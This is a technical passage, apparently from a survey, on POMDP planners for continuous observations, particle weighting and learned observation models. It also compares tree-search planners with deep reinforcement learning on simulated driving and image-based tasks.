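Sampling keeps the tree small, but it causes a less obvious failure. Suppose the siren detector reports a loudness with many decimals. Readings below 1 correspond to silence, and readings from 1 to 2 to an alarm. Within each range, every value is equally likely whether or not there is an ambulance, so this detector provides the same information as the old one. The value of listening should therefore still be 0.52 if the car takes one reading and then decides, without discounting.

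A planner that samples 500 states from the starting belief will draw about 450 with a clear road and 50 with an ambulance. It then simulates a reading for each state:

- With the old detector, 360 clear states and 5 ambulance states end up in the silence branch. The belief there is 5/365, or 0.014, which is correct. Crossing in this branch earns 360 − 5 × 20 = 260 in total, or 0.52 per sampled state.
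- With the new detector, no two readings are the same, so the 500 states end up in 500 branches. In 450 of these the only state is a clear road, and the planner chooses to cross. In the other 50 it chooses to wait. The average is 450/500, or 0.9.

The planner has computed 0.9, the value of a perfect detector. It would compute the same value if the detector produced only noise.

This error does the most harm when the planner must give up some reward to get good information. Suppose the car can switch off a noisy fan at a loss of 0.1 in reward, after which the detector catches 99 ambulances in 100 and gives false alarms only 5 times in 100. The true value of listening with the fan off is 0.735, well above 0.52. The planner computes 0.8 with the fan off and 0.9 with it on, so it never switches off the fan.

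Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) analysed this failure in POMCP in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*. With continuous observations, every simulation creates a new branch, so the tree never grows beyond its first layer. Progressive widening lets the tree grow deeper by limiting the number of branches to kNᵅ, where N is the number of visits so far and the designer chooses k and α. Once the tree reaches the limit, further simulations reuse existing branches. But each branch still holds only the state that created it. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a slightly modified version of this algorithm converges to the QMDP value, the value of acting as if the state will be visible after the next step, so more computing time brings it closer to that value instead of the correct one.

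The experiments match the theorem. In Light Dark, an agent on a line has to stop at position 0 but can locate itself accurately only near position 10, so it should go there first. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can find its target with active sonar, but the sonar alerts the target. In the lane-change problem, a car learns how other drivers behave simply by driving among them.

| Planner | States per branch | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Lane changes |
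|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | (assumes full visibility) | −6.4 | 28.0 | not run |
| POMCP with widening | one | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | one, if observations are continuous | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| POMCPOW | many, weighted | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | many, weighted | 57.2 | 77.4 | 21.4 |

On the first two tasks, the one-state planners score about the same as QMDP. On the lane-change problem, DESPOT scores best, because the car doesn't have to give up reward to get information and a deeper search helps more than accurate beliefs.

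The failure can also make a planner take excessive risks. In *DESPOT-α*, Garg, Hsu and Lee (2019) tested a robot that chases an opponent across a grid with dangerous cells and strays from its intended direction 30% of the time. Its laser readings can take about 10⁸ values. DESPOT sent the robot diagonally past the dangerous cells. Considered separately, each sampled future has some diagonal route that avoids them, but the robot cannot predict which future will occur. DESPOT's average score was −22.0, compared with −4.5 for a planner that kept many states in each branch.

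### Weighted particles

Planners can fix this by letting sampled states, or particles, share a branch even if they would have produced different readings. Each particle is weighted by the probability, or probability density, of the branch's reading in that state. In the junction example, suppose a branch's reading is a loudness of 0.3172, which has a density of 0.1 with an ambulance and 0.8 without one. The 50 ambulance particles have a total weight of 5 and the 450 clear ones have 360, so the belief that there is an ambulance is 5/365, or about 0.014, which is again correct.

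POMCPOW (Sunberg and Kochenderfer) combines these weights with progressive widening. When a simulation reuses a branch, POMCPOW adds the new state and its weight to that branch, then continues from a state drawn in proportion to the weights. Frequently visited branches therefore build up more detailed beliefs. The designer still has to tune k and α to the problem. The best settings reported in *An On-Line POMDP Solver for Continuous Observation Spaces* (Hoerger and Kurniawati, 2020) allow only about four branches per action after 10,000 visits for Light Dark, but about 17 for a robot looking for a gap between obstacles.

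DESPOT-α puts all K particles into every branch and samples only a few observations per action, ten in Garg and colleagues' experiments. With 5 actions and 5 levels, a complete tree would again have 312 million beliefs at the bottom. DESPOT-α reduces computation by calculating a plan's α-vector, which has one value per particle, only once and applying it to every neighbouring branch with that branch's own weights.

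On a version of Tiger with 20,000 possible readings per listening action, DESPOT never chose the more accurate of two ways of listening, which carried an extra penalty of 0.2. It scored −4.0 on average, while DESPOT-α scored 6.2. But DESPOT-α did worse than DESPOT (4.8 against 6.2) on a navigation task in which every action was equally informative, because moving all the particles left it less time to search ahead. When both planners ran on a graphics processor, DESPOT-α did better than DESPOT on this task.

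Hoerger and Kurniawati's planner, LABECOP, stores complete simulated episodes instead of branching on observations. Whenever a new episode produces a reading, LABECOP reweights the stored episodes that took the same actions, which gives an approximate belief for every reading it samples. In the task with a gap between obstacles, the penalty is 50 for a scan and 1,000 for a collision. LABECOP's average score was 534, while the four other planners averaged between 344 and 387. With those planners, the robot stopped scanning whether observations were grouped coarsely or finely. With coarse grouping, they could not find a plan that suited all the merged beliefs, and with fine grouping, they could not search far enough ahead to determine that the benefit of several scans would outweigh the penalties.

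LABECOP's advantage depends on the task. On a robot arm with seven continuous readings, an older planner that grouped the readings into at most three branches scored the same as LABECOP, because the sensor errors were small and most beliefs were nearly alike. LABECOP also slows down as it plans, because it has to reweight a growing collection of episodes for each new one.

AdaOPS merges branches with similar beliefs and adapts the number of particles to the belief. *Adaptive Online Packing-Guided Search for POMDPs* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that, under mild assumptions and with enough planning time, AdaOPS finds a policy within ε of optimal with high probability. Lim and colleagues note that this proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm. In their tests on Light Dark, AdaOPS scored highest among the planners, at 61.7, but a simple handwritten rule (go to the light,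 then to the goal) scored 62.0.

### How many particles a planner needs

Lim and colleagues also proved a general result about weighted particles. They replace the POMDP with a fully observed problem in which each "state" is a set of C weighted particles. Any planner for fully observed problems can then solve it. The question is how far the best action values in this particle problem can be from those in the POMDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most 2λ/(1 − γ) if C is at least the larger of

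(4 V d / λ)² and (64 V² / λ²) · ( D ln( 24 |A|^((D+1)/D) V² D / λ² ) + ln(1/δ) )

Here V is the largest possible total reward, D is the planning horizon in steps, |A| is the number of actions, and d measures how informative the observations can be. The formula does not include the number of states or observations.

The term d comes from the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the largest possible ratio of the probability of a sequence of observations given one course of events to the average probability of that sequence over all courses. At the junction, the ratio is 0.9/0.27, or 3.3, for one alarm and 6.9 for two. The alarms raise the belief in an ambulance by these same factors, from 0.10 to 0.33 after one alarm and to 0.69 after two. The detector with many decimals has infinitely many possible readings but exactly the same ratios, because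 the noise in the decimals cancels out.

Precise sensors make d large. If a car could be anywhere on a 100-metre stretch of road and a camera image locates it to within a centimetre, the ratio is about 10,000. With 500 particles spread along the road, the chance that any lies in the right centimetre is about 5%, so there is usually no accurate particle to give a high weight. A longer horizon can also increase d, because d covers whole sequences. If each step brings a new 50–50 uncertainty and the next observation resolves it, the ratio doubles every step and reaches 1,024 after ten. The search tree also grows exponentially with the horizon, and Lim and colleagues describe both the guarantees and the practical algorithms as highly sensitive to the horizon's length.

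A planner needs more particles when images reveal a lot about a detailed state, or when it has to plan many steps ahead. A large number of possible images does not by itself increase the number of particles needed. For example, if an image shows only whether a traffic light is red or green, and the observation model O(z|s) is known, a planner needs no more particles for 10^24,082 possible images than for two equally informative readings.

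The theorem is a very loose guide to how many particles a planner actually needs. For a junction problem with two actions, two steps and γ = 0.95, it requires about 10¹⁴ particles to guarantee values to within 0.1 with 95% probability. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, performance on Light Dark and Sub Hunt stopped improving at fewer than ten particles, while on three other tasks it kept rising gradually as they added more.

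### The missing observation model

Every method with weighted particles has to calculate O(z|s), up to a constant factor. This takes two numbers per state for a siren detector, but for a camera it takes a formula for the probability of any image in any state, covering weather, glare, dirt on the lens and everything else that affects the pixels. Schäfers and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a planner has such a formula, and point out that particle methods such as AdaOPS and LABECOP need one, like older planners.

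Simple approximations of how observations arise can make a planner's beliefs badly wrong. Suppose a designer treats pixels as independent, and a slight haze makes each of 10,000 pixel values 1% more probable if a traffic light is green than if it is red. The model multiplies these ratios and concludes that the image supports green 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times more strongly than red, even though the haze alone caused all 10,000 differences.

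A simulator that produces realistic images does not solve the problem either. POMCP can search with a simulator alone, but after a real observation, its basic belief update keeps only the simulated states that produced exactly the same observation. If just 100 pixels flicker at random between two values, a simulated image from the correct state will match the real one about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Sunberg and Kochenderfer argue that any robust belief update needs a way to measure how well a state fits an observation, and that an approximate observation model may be enough.

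Developers can train a neural network to provide that measure. *VOiLA* (2026) learns one model that generates observations for the search and another that scores how well an observation fits a state. Only the relative weights matter, so the scores do not have to be true probabilities. At the junction, weights of 1 and 8 give the same belief as 0.1 and 0.8. The scoring model therefore does not have to make the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1, which is one of the hardest parts of modelling images. During the search, *VOiLA* also generates compact codes instead of full images.

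The remaining difficulty is the number of calculations. To expand one belief with 5 actions, 500 particles and 10 sampled observations per action, DESPOT-α must calculate 25,000 values of O(z|s). If a network took 0.1 milliseconds per value, one expansion would take 2.5 seconds, and a search requires many expansions. Processing many inputs at once reduces this time considerably, but Garg and colleagues still name the slow generation of images and 3D maps as a main remaining problem that makes forward search "prohibitively slow".

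The classifier-based hybrid of Schäfers and colleagues avoids the need for a probability model of images.

### Planning with a cheaper model

After each real observation, the belief update needs the observation model for only one image. The search needs it for thousands of imagined ones. It is therefore natural to use an accurate, expensive network for the real update and a cheaper one for the search. Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2024), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, worked out how much this can distort the planned values. They measure the disagreement between the expensive model p and the cheap model q in each state:

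Δ(s) = ∫ |p(z|s) − q(z|s)| dz

This is 0 if the two models agree and 2 if they have no observations in common. For any given policy, they proved that

|value under p − value under q| ≤ Σᵢ Vᵢ · E( Δ(sᵢ) )

where Vᵢ is the largest total reward, positive or negative, that is still possible from step i, and the expectation is over the states the policy visits when the search uses the cheap model.

At the junction, p is the detector that catches six ambulances in ten and q is the one that catches nine. Δ is then 0.6 if there is an ambulance and 0 if there is not, which averages 0.06 at the starting belief. With one reading followed by one decision, the largest reward magnitude is 20, so the bound is 1.2. Crossing when the detector is silent is worth 0.52 under q and −0.08 under p, so the actual difference is 0.60. This bound is more useful than one based on the worst error in any state, because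 disagreement counts only in states the plan is likely to reach.

The planner never has to run the computationally intensive model during the search. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues calculate Δ in advance at a large sample of states, and the planner combines the stored values according to how likely each state is to come next. They also prove that the bound still holds with high probability, apart from a small added error, when the planner uses particles and a finite search.

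In a simulated test of the method, a robot had to reach a gate without hitting the walls. The detailed model was a mixture of 1,126 bell curves, and the simple one was a single bell curve. Planning with the simple model was much faster, even including the time to compute the bound. A cautious policy that subtracted the bound from each action's value tended to avoid the area around the beacons. The robot's readings were most accurate there, but it was also the only area where the two models differed.

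The observations in this test were positions on a plane, and the bound may not carry over well to raw images. Suppose two models of a 10,000-pixel image differ only in that one assumes 5% more Gaussian noise in each pixel. That difference might never change a decision, but over so many pixels it pushes Δ above 1.99. The bound is then almost as large as the greatest difference the rewards allow, so it is not useful. Comparing the models on compact codes or image features would avoid this, if those features kept everything relevant to the decision. The theorem also measures the faster model only against the slower one. If the slower network was never trained on fog, the bound does not reveal its errors in fog.

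### States, actions and the time limit

Large state spaces also cause difficulties, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A street with 20 pedestrians who each have 10 possible destinations has 10²⁰ combinations of destinations alone. Using particles avoids storing a probability for each combination, and Garg and colleagues planned for a robot with about 10³⁹ possible states. But a sample can miss important possibilities, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that DESPOT may need exponentially many scenarios in the worst case. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) reports that uncertainty in high-dimensional beliefs makes value estimates vary more, so reliable long-range planning needs many more simulations.

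Sampling helps less with actions than with observations. A modest random sample of observations can give a good estimate of an average, but a planner needs the best action, and a random sample may not contain it. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) calls continuous action spaces "much more difficult to accommodate" than continuous observation spaces and proposes a method to guide which new actions to try. Even a moderate number of actions can be too many if each simulation is slow. On the robot arm, which had 16 actions, Hoerger and Kurniawati found that DESPOT took about three seconds to expand a single belief with only 50 scenarios, although they had allowed two seconds for the whole decision.

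A self-driving car that makes ten decisions per second has 0.1 seconds for each. To look six seconds ahead, it must plan 60 steps, and with only three possible actions per step, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ action sequences.

Garg and colleagues tested DESPOT-α on this kind of task in simulation. The car followed a straight line through a crowd and chose every 0.1 seconds whether to accelerate, brake or hold its speed, without knowing where each pedestrian was heading. On an ordinary processor, DESPOT-α could handle only 100 scenarios in the time available, and the car hit someone about once every 740 metres. Garg and colleagues explain that many possible collisions never appeared in such a small sample. A danger with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be missing from a set of 100 independent scenarios about nine times out of ten. With a graphics processor and 1,000 scenarios, the car collided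 about once every 3.4 kilometres and also travelled slightly further in each run.

Faster hardware and software continue to help. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, report a planner for parallel processors that is at least 20 times as efficient as an earlier parallel one. However, a twentyfold gain is not enough to search one level deeper in a complete tree with three actions and ten sampled observations per action, because each further level multiplies the work by 30. Real-time planners depend on selective search and a good default policy for everything beyond it. Garg and colleagues say that ordinary DESPOT, which managed 200 scenarios, mostly followed its hand-designed default policy.

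In the crowd test, the planner acted within 0.1 seconds even though there were more than 10⁶⁵ possible observations. But these observations were the positions of the 12 nearest pedestrians, and the search used a simple bell curve around each position as its observation model. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's lane-change planner likewise received the exact position and speed of every vehicle. Both planners started from a short list of road users, and neither test included extracting that list from camera images or laser scans.

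## Simulated tests of planners against deep reinforcement learning

Among the claimed advantages of planners, the easiest to check is that they find better policies than end-to-end learning, because researchers can run both kinds of controller on the same simulated task. The outcome depends a good deal on the controllers' inputs. If both are given the positions of nearby road users, the planner does not have to work from images, which it has difficulty with. Such tests should therefore favour planners, but their results are mixed.

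### Pedestrians in front of a car

The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) records how cars hit pedestrians on German roads, for example when someone steps out from behind a parked vehicle. In 2019, Pusse and Klusch, in *Hybrid Online POMDP Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safer Self-Driving Cars*, turned nine of its accident types into about 38,000 simulated scenes. They compared four controllers:

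- IS-DESPOT-p, a version of the DESPOT planner that samples rare, dangerous outcomes more often than they would occur;
- NavA3C-p, a recurrent deep reinforcement learning policy trained on a million simulated episodes;
- HyLEAP, a hybrid in which a similar network estimates the value of beliefs in the planner's search tree;
- a basic reactive controller, for reference.

The car received the exact position of every visible pedestrian within 50 metres, but not where the pedestrian was heading. The learned policy received this information as a small drawing of the map and the car's path, not a camera image. A separate path-planning program handled the steering for the planner, the learned policy and the hybrid, so their only actions were to speed up, slow down or hold speed. The reward was +1,000 for reaching the goal, −500 for a near miss and −1,000 for hitting someone. Many test scenes had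 pedestrians who were faster, slower or further away than any in training.

| Controller | Crashes (%) | Impact speed (km/h) | Near misses (%) | Time to goal (s) | Execution time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DESPOT-p (planner) | 2.95 | 16.4 | 6.2 | 13.7 | 0.27 |
| NavA3C-p (deep RL) | 3.88 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 13.6 | 0.01 |
| HyLEAP (hybrid) | 3.01 | 14.3 | 8.2 | 13.2 | 0.28 |
| Reactive controller | 3.29 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 15.2 | 0.001 |

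The learned policy crashed about a third more often than the planner. With roughly 18,000 test scenes, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of scenes, but Pusse and Klusch describe only one training run, and another might have produced a better or worse policy. The planner and the hybrid performed too similarly on average to rank. The hybrid was the safest in five of the nine accident types, the planner in three and the learned policy in one. The reactive controller crashed less often than the learned policy, and when it did hit someone, the car was moving at about a third of the planner's impact speed, but its drives lasted about a second and a half longer.

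The learned policy and the planner crashed for different reasons. The learned policy did badly with pedestrians who moved differently from those in training. If someone was crossing slowly and far away, the car stopped correctly but often accelerated again too early. The planner needed several observations to shift its belief about where a pedestrian was going, which took too long when the pedestrian was fast and close. It also failed to react in time to some slow pedestrians about 35 metres ahead, because none of its sampled futures contained a crash until it was too late to brake.

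In two further tests, the planner handled a new situation well only when its model covered it. In the first, four pedestrians crossed from both sides. The planner's model already covered any number of pedestrians from any direction, but the learned policy had trained only with two pedestrians crossing from the right. The learned policy crashed in 15.2% of scenes, compared with 6.6% for the planner, 6.3% for the hybrid and 10.9% for the reactive controller. In the second test, a pedestrian zigzagged along the pavement, which violates the planner's assumption that people walk straight to a goal. The planner's belief lagged behind each change of direction, and the car trailed the pedestrian to the end of the drive instead of overtaking. The learned policy had never encountered zigzagging either, but it overtook quickly and safely.

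### A later test with the opposite ranking

*HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) reports a similar comparison with another driving simulator, about 23,000 scenes and newer learning algorithms. This time the planner crashed most often.

| Controller | Crashes (%) | Near misses (%) | Time to goal (s) | Execution time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DESPOTp (planner) | 18.4 | 18.9 | 16.9 | 0.25 |
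| NavA2C (deep RL) | 13.5 | 24.0 | 13.7 | 0.10 |
| NavPPO (deep RL) | 14.6 | 10.2 | 12.7 | 0.03 |
| HyLEAP (hybrid) | 13.3 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 0.23 |
| HyPlan (hybrid) | 12.4 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 0.16 |

Essentially the same planner crashed six times as often as in 2019, so the crash rates reflect the choice of scenes at least as much as the controller. The simulator, the scenes and the learners all changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It still rules out the general claim that planners are safer than deep reinforcement learning when both know where the visible pedestrians are.

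The hybrids had the lowest crash rates in this test. HyPlan uses a trained network to estimate the value of each belief in the search tree. It runs the network ten times with random parts switched off and treats close agreement between the ten estimates as high confidence. When confidence is high, the search stops at that belief, which cut the average tree from 543 beliefs to 16. HyPlan corrects the confidence using a separate set of scenes. When Pfaffmann and colleagues removed this correction, the search stopped too readily, and the car decided faster but was less safe than with any other variant.

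HyPlan's car also took 57% longer to reach its goal than NavPPO's, so some of its safety may come from driving cautiously. Caution may also have affected the results in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021), which simulated a crowded, unregulated junction in Addis Ababa with 110 cars, buses, motorcycles and pedestrians. The planner, a parallel version of DESPOT, had 0.3 seconds per decision. The deep reinforcement learning policy, which learned from 300,000 recorded steps in about 20 hours of training, had few near misses but drove very slowly. Cai and Hsu explain that the policy collided so often early in training that it rarely experienced the benefit of speeding up.

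The hybrid method, LeTS-Drive, trains a network to imitate the planner's decisions, uses the network to guide the planner's next searches, and then trains the network on the improved decisions from those searches. After training, the network alone, without any search, performed about as well as the original planner. So a network of this kind could represent a good driving policy, and the difficulty was learning one from rewards with so little data.

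When it also used search, this version of LeTS-Drive had near misses in 0.57% of time steps, 43% lower than the planner's 1.00%. But it also drove more slowly, at 2.7 metres per second compared with the planner's 3.5. Per metre travelled, the reduction is about 27%, which is still a clear improvement.

LeTS-Drive also keeps a form of the planner's optimality guarantee. The search calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the value of each new belief, and replaces the network's estimate v with

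min( max(l, v), u )

Even a very wrong estimate therefore cannot take the value outside the bounds. With unlimited search time, the planner converges to the same policy it would find without the network. When Cai and Hsu removed this step, the planner became too optimistic and had more near misses throughout training.

### How much the choice of learner matters

A comparison with a poorly tuned learner is weak evidence about learning in general, because tuning can greatly affect results. Standard reinforcement learning with a recurrent network had often performed poorly in papers before *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021). Ni and colleagues tuned such a learner and tested it in 21 environments that other researchers had used to present more specialised methods. It matched or outperformed those methods in 18.

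Ni and colleagues found that some seemingly minor design choices can decide how well a program learns. Their program learned two simple tasks when the part that picks actions and the part that estimates values had separate recurrent networks, but learned neither when the two parts shared one. On a simulated four-legged robot with hidden velocities, replacing one standard training algorithm, TD3, with another, SAC, raised the score from 311 to 2,124. On a two-legged robot with hidden positions, shortening the training sequences from 64 steps to 5 more than doubled the score. These are the largest effects they found for each choice, but they exceed many of the gaps that researchers report between methods.

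All the competing methods in these tests were also learners, and none was a belief-based planner with a correct model, so the results do not show that learning outperforms planning. They show that the performance of an off-the-shelf learner can understate what deep reinforcement learning can achieve. In experiments without images, Hudák and colleagues found that recurrent policies could scale to larger POMDPs than a leading planner could.

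### Tree search with learned image models

With camera images, a planner first needs a substitute for the observation model. Visual Tree Search, introduced by Deglurkar, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning-based Planning for Vision POMDPs*, learns one from pairs of states and images. It trains three networks:

- a scoring network, which takes an image and a state and gives a weight for how well they fit;
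- a proposal network, which takes an image and suggests states that could have produced it;
- a generating network, which takes a state and produces an image that the camera might deliver there.

After each real image, the planner moves its particles with the transition model and reweights them with the scoring network. The proposal network replaces some particles with new ones it proposes, so the belief can recover if no particle is near the true state. During the search, the generating network supplies imagined images, and the scoring network uses each one to compute a new belief. The search algorithm is PFT-DPW, which keeps many weighted particles in every branch.

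All three networks can be trained on randomly chosen states and their images, without rewards or a working policy. A reinforcement learner gathers its data with its own early policies, which often reach little of the environment beyond the places where they fail.

Deglurkar and colleagues tested the method in a version of Light Dark with images from a real building. A robot must navigate a hallway to a goal while avoiding a trap, using 32 × 32 pixel colour images that are heavily speckled in the dark part of the hallway. They compared the method with three methods that learn by interacting with the environment. DVRL is an end-to-end policy with a learned internal belief. PlaNet learns its own model of the environment and uses it to plan. DualSMC combines learned particle weights with a planner that does not consider future observations.

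| Method | Success (%) | Success with blacked-out squares (%) | Reward with new traps | Training time (hours) | Time per decision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Tree Search | 99.6 | 97.0 | 85 | 9 | 0.76 |
| DualSMC | 99.0 | 78.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.06 |
| DVRL | 76.1 | 72.9 | −136 | 81 | 0.008 |
| PlaNet | 72.7 | 36.8 | 35 | 157 | 0.06 |

DualSMC's figures exclude four of its ten training runs, in which the robot never learned to reach the goal. Counting these as failures would reduce its success rate from 99% to about 59%. On an easier task with radar-like readings instead of images, Visual Tree Search succeeded 97.6% of the time and DVRL 91.0%. That difference may be due to chance, because DVRL's standard error was 8.4 percentage points.

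In the most informative test, Deglurkar and colleagues covered part of each image from the dark region with a black square, which none of the methods had encountered in training. Visual Tree Search performed almost as well as before, while PlaNet's success rate halved. DVRL lost only about three points, so its main weakness was a policy that was already unreliable without the new noise.

The test with new traps is a less fair comparison. Visual Tree Search avoided the traps because its search could look up the changed rewards. The trained networks drove through them because they had no input that revealed where the traps were. The test demonstrates a practical advantage of planners, which can use a new reward function without retraining. It does not show that an end-to-end policy would ignore a new hazard that its camera could see.

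Deglurkar and colleagues also gave their planner the correct transition model. To check whether this was an unfair advantage, they gave DualSMC the same model on the easier task and found no significant difference. However, Visual Tree Search took about a hundred times as long as DVRL to choose an action. Newer planners such as *VOiLA* address this delay by running learned models on large batches of states at once.

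### A classifier in place of the observation model

A planner does not have to generate or score whole images if all it needs from them is a few facts, such as the colour of a traffic light. An image classifier already estimates these facts. Its output f(s|z) is the probability of a state given an image, whereas the belief update calls for the reverse, O(z|s). Schäfers and colleagues convert one into the other using Bayes' rule:

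O(z|s) = Pr(s|z) · Pr(z) / Pr(s)

The term Pr(z) is the same for every state, so it cancels in the belief update. If all states are equally likely before the image arrives, Pr(s) cancels as well. That leaves

b′(s′) ∝ f(s′|z) · Σₛ T(s′|s, a) b(s)

The planner multiplies its prediction by the classifier's output and rescales the result. If there are other sensors, such as a siren detector, it also multiplies by their ordinary observation probabilities.

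Suppose a light can be only green or red, and the planner predicts green with probability 0.9. If the classifier gives green a probability of 0.8, the weights are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for green and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for red, so the new belief in green is 0.72/0.74, or 0.97. But if the classifier wrongly gives red a probability of 0.99, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for green and 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 for red, and this single error lowers the belief in green to 0.08. If the light stays green and the same glare causes the same error in the next image, the belief falls below 0.001.

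Schäfers and colleagues offer two ways to limit this damage, both based on an estimate of the classifier's uncertainty from 0 to 1. The threshold method discards the classifier's output if the uncertainty is above a chosen limit. The weighting method mixes the output with equal probabilities for all colours, in proportion to the uncertainty, and discards the output if the uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

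| What happens to the output "99% red" | New belief in green |
|---|---|
| The planner uses it unchanged | 0.08 |
| Weighting, with an uncertainty of 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Weighting, with an uncertainty of 0.3 | 0.63 |
| The planner discards it | 0.90 |

Either method works only if the uncertainty estimate is high when the classifier is wrong. The simplest estimate, 1 minus the classifier's highest probability, is 0.01 here and barely helps. Schäfers and colleagues mostly use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. HyPlan does something similar with its value estimates.

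They prove that the new update gives the right belief if the classifier's probabilities are exact. The proof assumes that the image depends only on the visual part of the state, such as the colour of the light, and that the states in this part are equally likely beforehand. If the image also depends on something else, such as the position of an ambulance in view, the update wastes information. Breaking the second assumption can bias the belief. Suppose 80% of the training images show green lights, and snow now covers the light completely. A well-calibrated classifier will output 0.8 for green because green was common in training. The planner will treat this as evidence and raise its belief that the light is green from 0.5 to 0.8, although the image revealed nothing. Dividing each colour's probability by that colour's share of the training data corrects the error.

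The theorem also does not bound the loss from a slightly inaccurate classifier, so HSVI's optimality guarantee carries over in full only if the classifier is exact.

### The classifier-based planner against DQN

Schäfers and colleagues combined this update with HSVI and with POMCP, and compared both with DQN, the deep Q-learning method that originated with the Atari experiments. They used three kinds of task:

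- In Intersection, a car approaches a traffic light, shown in real photographs, and listens for an ambulance. Entering on red costs 100, entering while an ambulance is coming costs a further 200, and waiting costs 1 per step.
- In FlowerGrid, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid. Each cell shows a photograph of a different kind of flower, and the agent has to pick one particular kind, avoid picking poisonous ones, and reach the far corner.
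- In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, guided by images from above. The small version has 16 cells and the large one 64.

Schäfers and colleagues also included two controllers based on partially supervised reinforcement learning (PSRL), which Lanier, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. In PSRL, the simulator provides the true state during training. One network learns to predict this state from images, and another learns to choose actions from the prediction. The designer trains both together on the sum of the usual reinforcement learning error and a weighted prediction error. In the two controllers tested, a classifier trained beforehand predicts the state, and either DQN or HSVI chooses the action. Neither controller combines the current prediction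 with earlier ones in a belief update.

| Controller | Intersection | FlowerGrid | Small FrozenLake | Large FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSVI with perfect vision | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| HSVI with the perception-based belief | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| HSVI with the current prediction (PSRL) | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| DQN with the current prediction (PSRL) | −4.03 | 40.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
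| DQN, end to end | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| POMCP with the perception-based belief | −15.7 | 30.8 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| HSVI ignoring the images | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The HSVI version beat end-to-end DQN on three of the four tasks, tied on the fourth, and performed nearly as well as a planner with perfect vision. However, much of its advantage came from the classifier rather than from planning. Giving DQN the classifier's predictions closed the whole gap on the large FrozenLake and about five-sixths of it at Intersection, but most of the gap remained on FlowerGrid.

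FlowerGrid is also the only task on which the full belief update clearly helped, raising HSVI's score from 45.1 to 56.6. The classifier made more mistakes there, and the update could correct them using information about where the agent had been and how it moves. On the other tasks, the classifier was good enough that using the current image alone worked just as well, and slightly better on Intersection.

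The POMCP version scored poorly. At Intersection it scored just below the planner that ignores images, although Schäfers and colleagues write that it beat that planner everywhere. Its score there, −15.7, averages only 10 episodes, compared with 1,000 for the other controllers. Entering on red carries a penalty of 100, so one such mistake changes the average by up to 10, and the score is very weak evidence of how well this version performs. Schäfers and colleagues attribute the poor results to a slow implementation. They found that POMCP's particles stayed close to the correct belief, which suggests that the search caused the problem, not the new update.

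### Noisy images

To test robustness, Schäfers and colleagues replaced a growing share of the images with corrupted ones. Some had enough speckle to reduce the classifier's accuracy to about 40%, and others were pure noise. On FlowerGrid and FrozenLake, the HSVI versions lost reward more slowly than the other methods. They did better than ignoring the images until nearly all the images were corrupted. DQN did about as well in two cases, with speckled images at Intersection and on the small FrozenLake, but it did worse in the others.

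The HSVI versions lost more at Intersection, the most road-like task, because the classifier there was often confident but wrong about noisy images. The uncertainty estimates were least effective as a safeguard on this task, because they could not detect these errors and the planner accepted them, as in the example of the classifier that was 99% sure of red.

No single setting worked best in every test. Discarding more of the classifier's outputs helped on Intersection when noise was frequent but hurt on FlowerGrid, probably because uncertain outputs there still narrowed the answer to a few kinds of flower. The images used for planning contained the same share of corrupted images as the test, so the planner was partly prepared for the noise. It would not be prepared in this way for an unfamiliar kind of glare on the road.

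### Whether the comparison was fair

In these experiments, the planner received the exact transition probabilities and rewards, and a set of labelled images. Its classifiers also started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. End-to-end DQN had 300,000 steps to learn both its image features and its policy from rewards. Mnih and colleagues' original DQN took a million frames just to phase out most of its random actions.

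DQN is also an old method, and Schäfers and colleagues used a standard implementation with mostly default settings and a stack of recent frames as its memory. Given the results of Ni and colleagues, deep reinforcement learning could probably do better. The results may also understate how well the PSRL versions can perform, because their classifier was kept fixed. In Lanier and colleagues' own experiments, training the state predictor and the policy together usually worked better than training one first and freezing it. Policies trained on true states did especially badly once they had to rely on predictions.

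Those experiments also show that labels do not always help. PSRL learned faster than end-to-end policies on most of the six simple control tasks. But on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the basic form of PSRL did worse than the end-to-end policy, which learned as well as a policy that received the true state.

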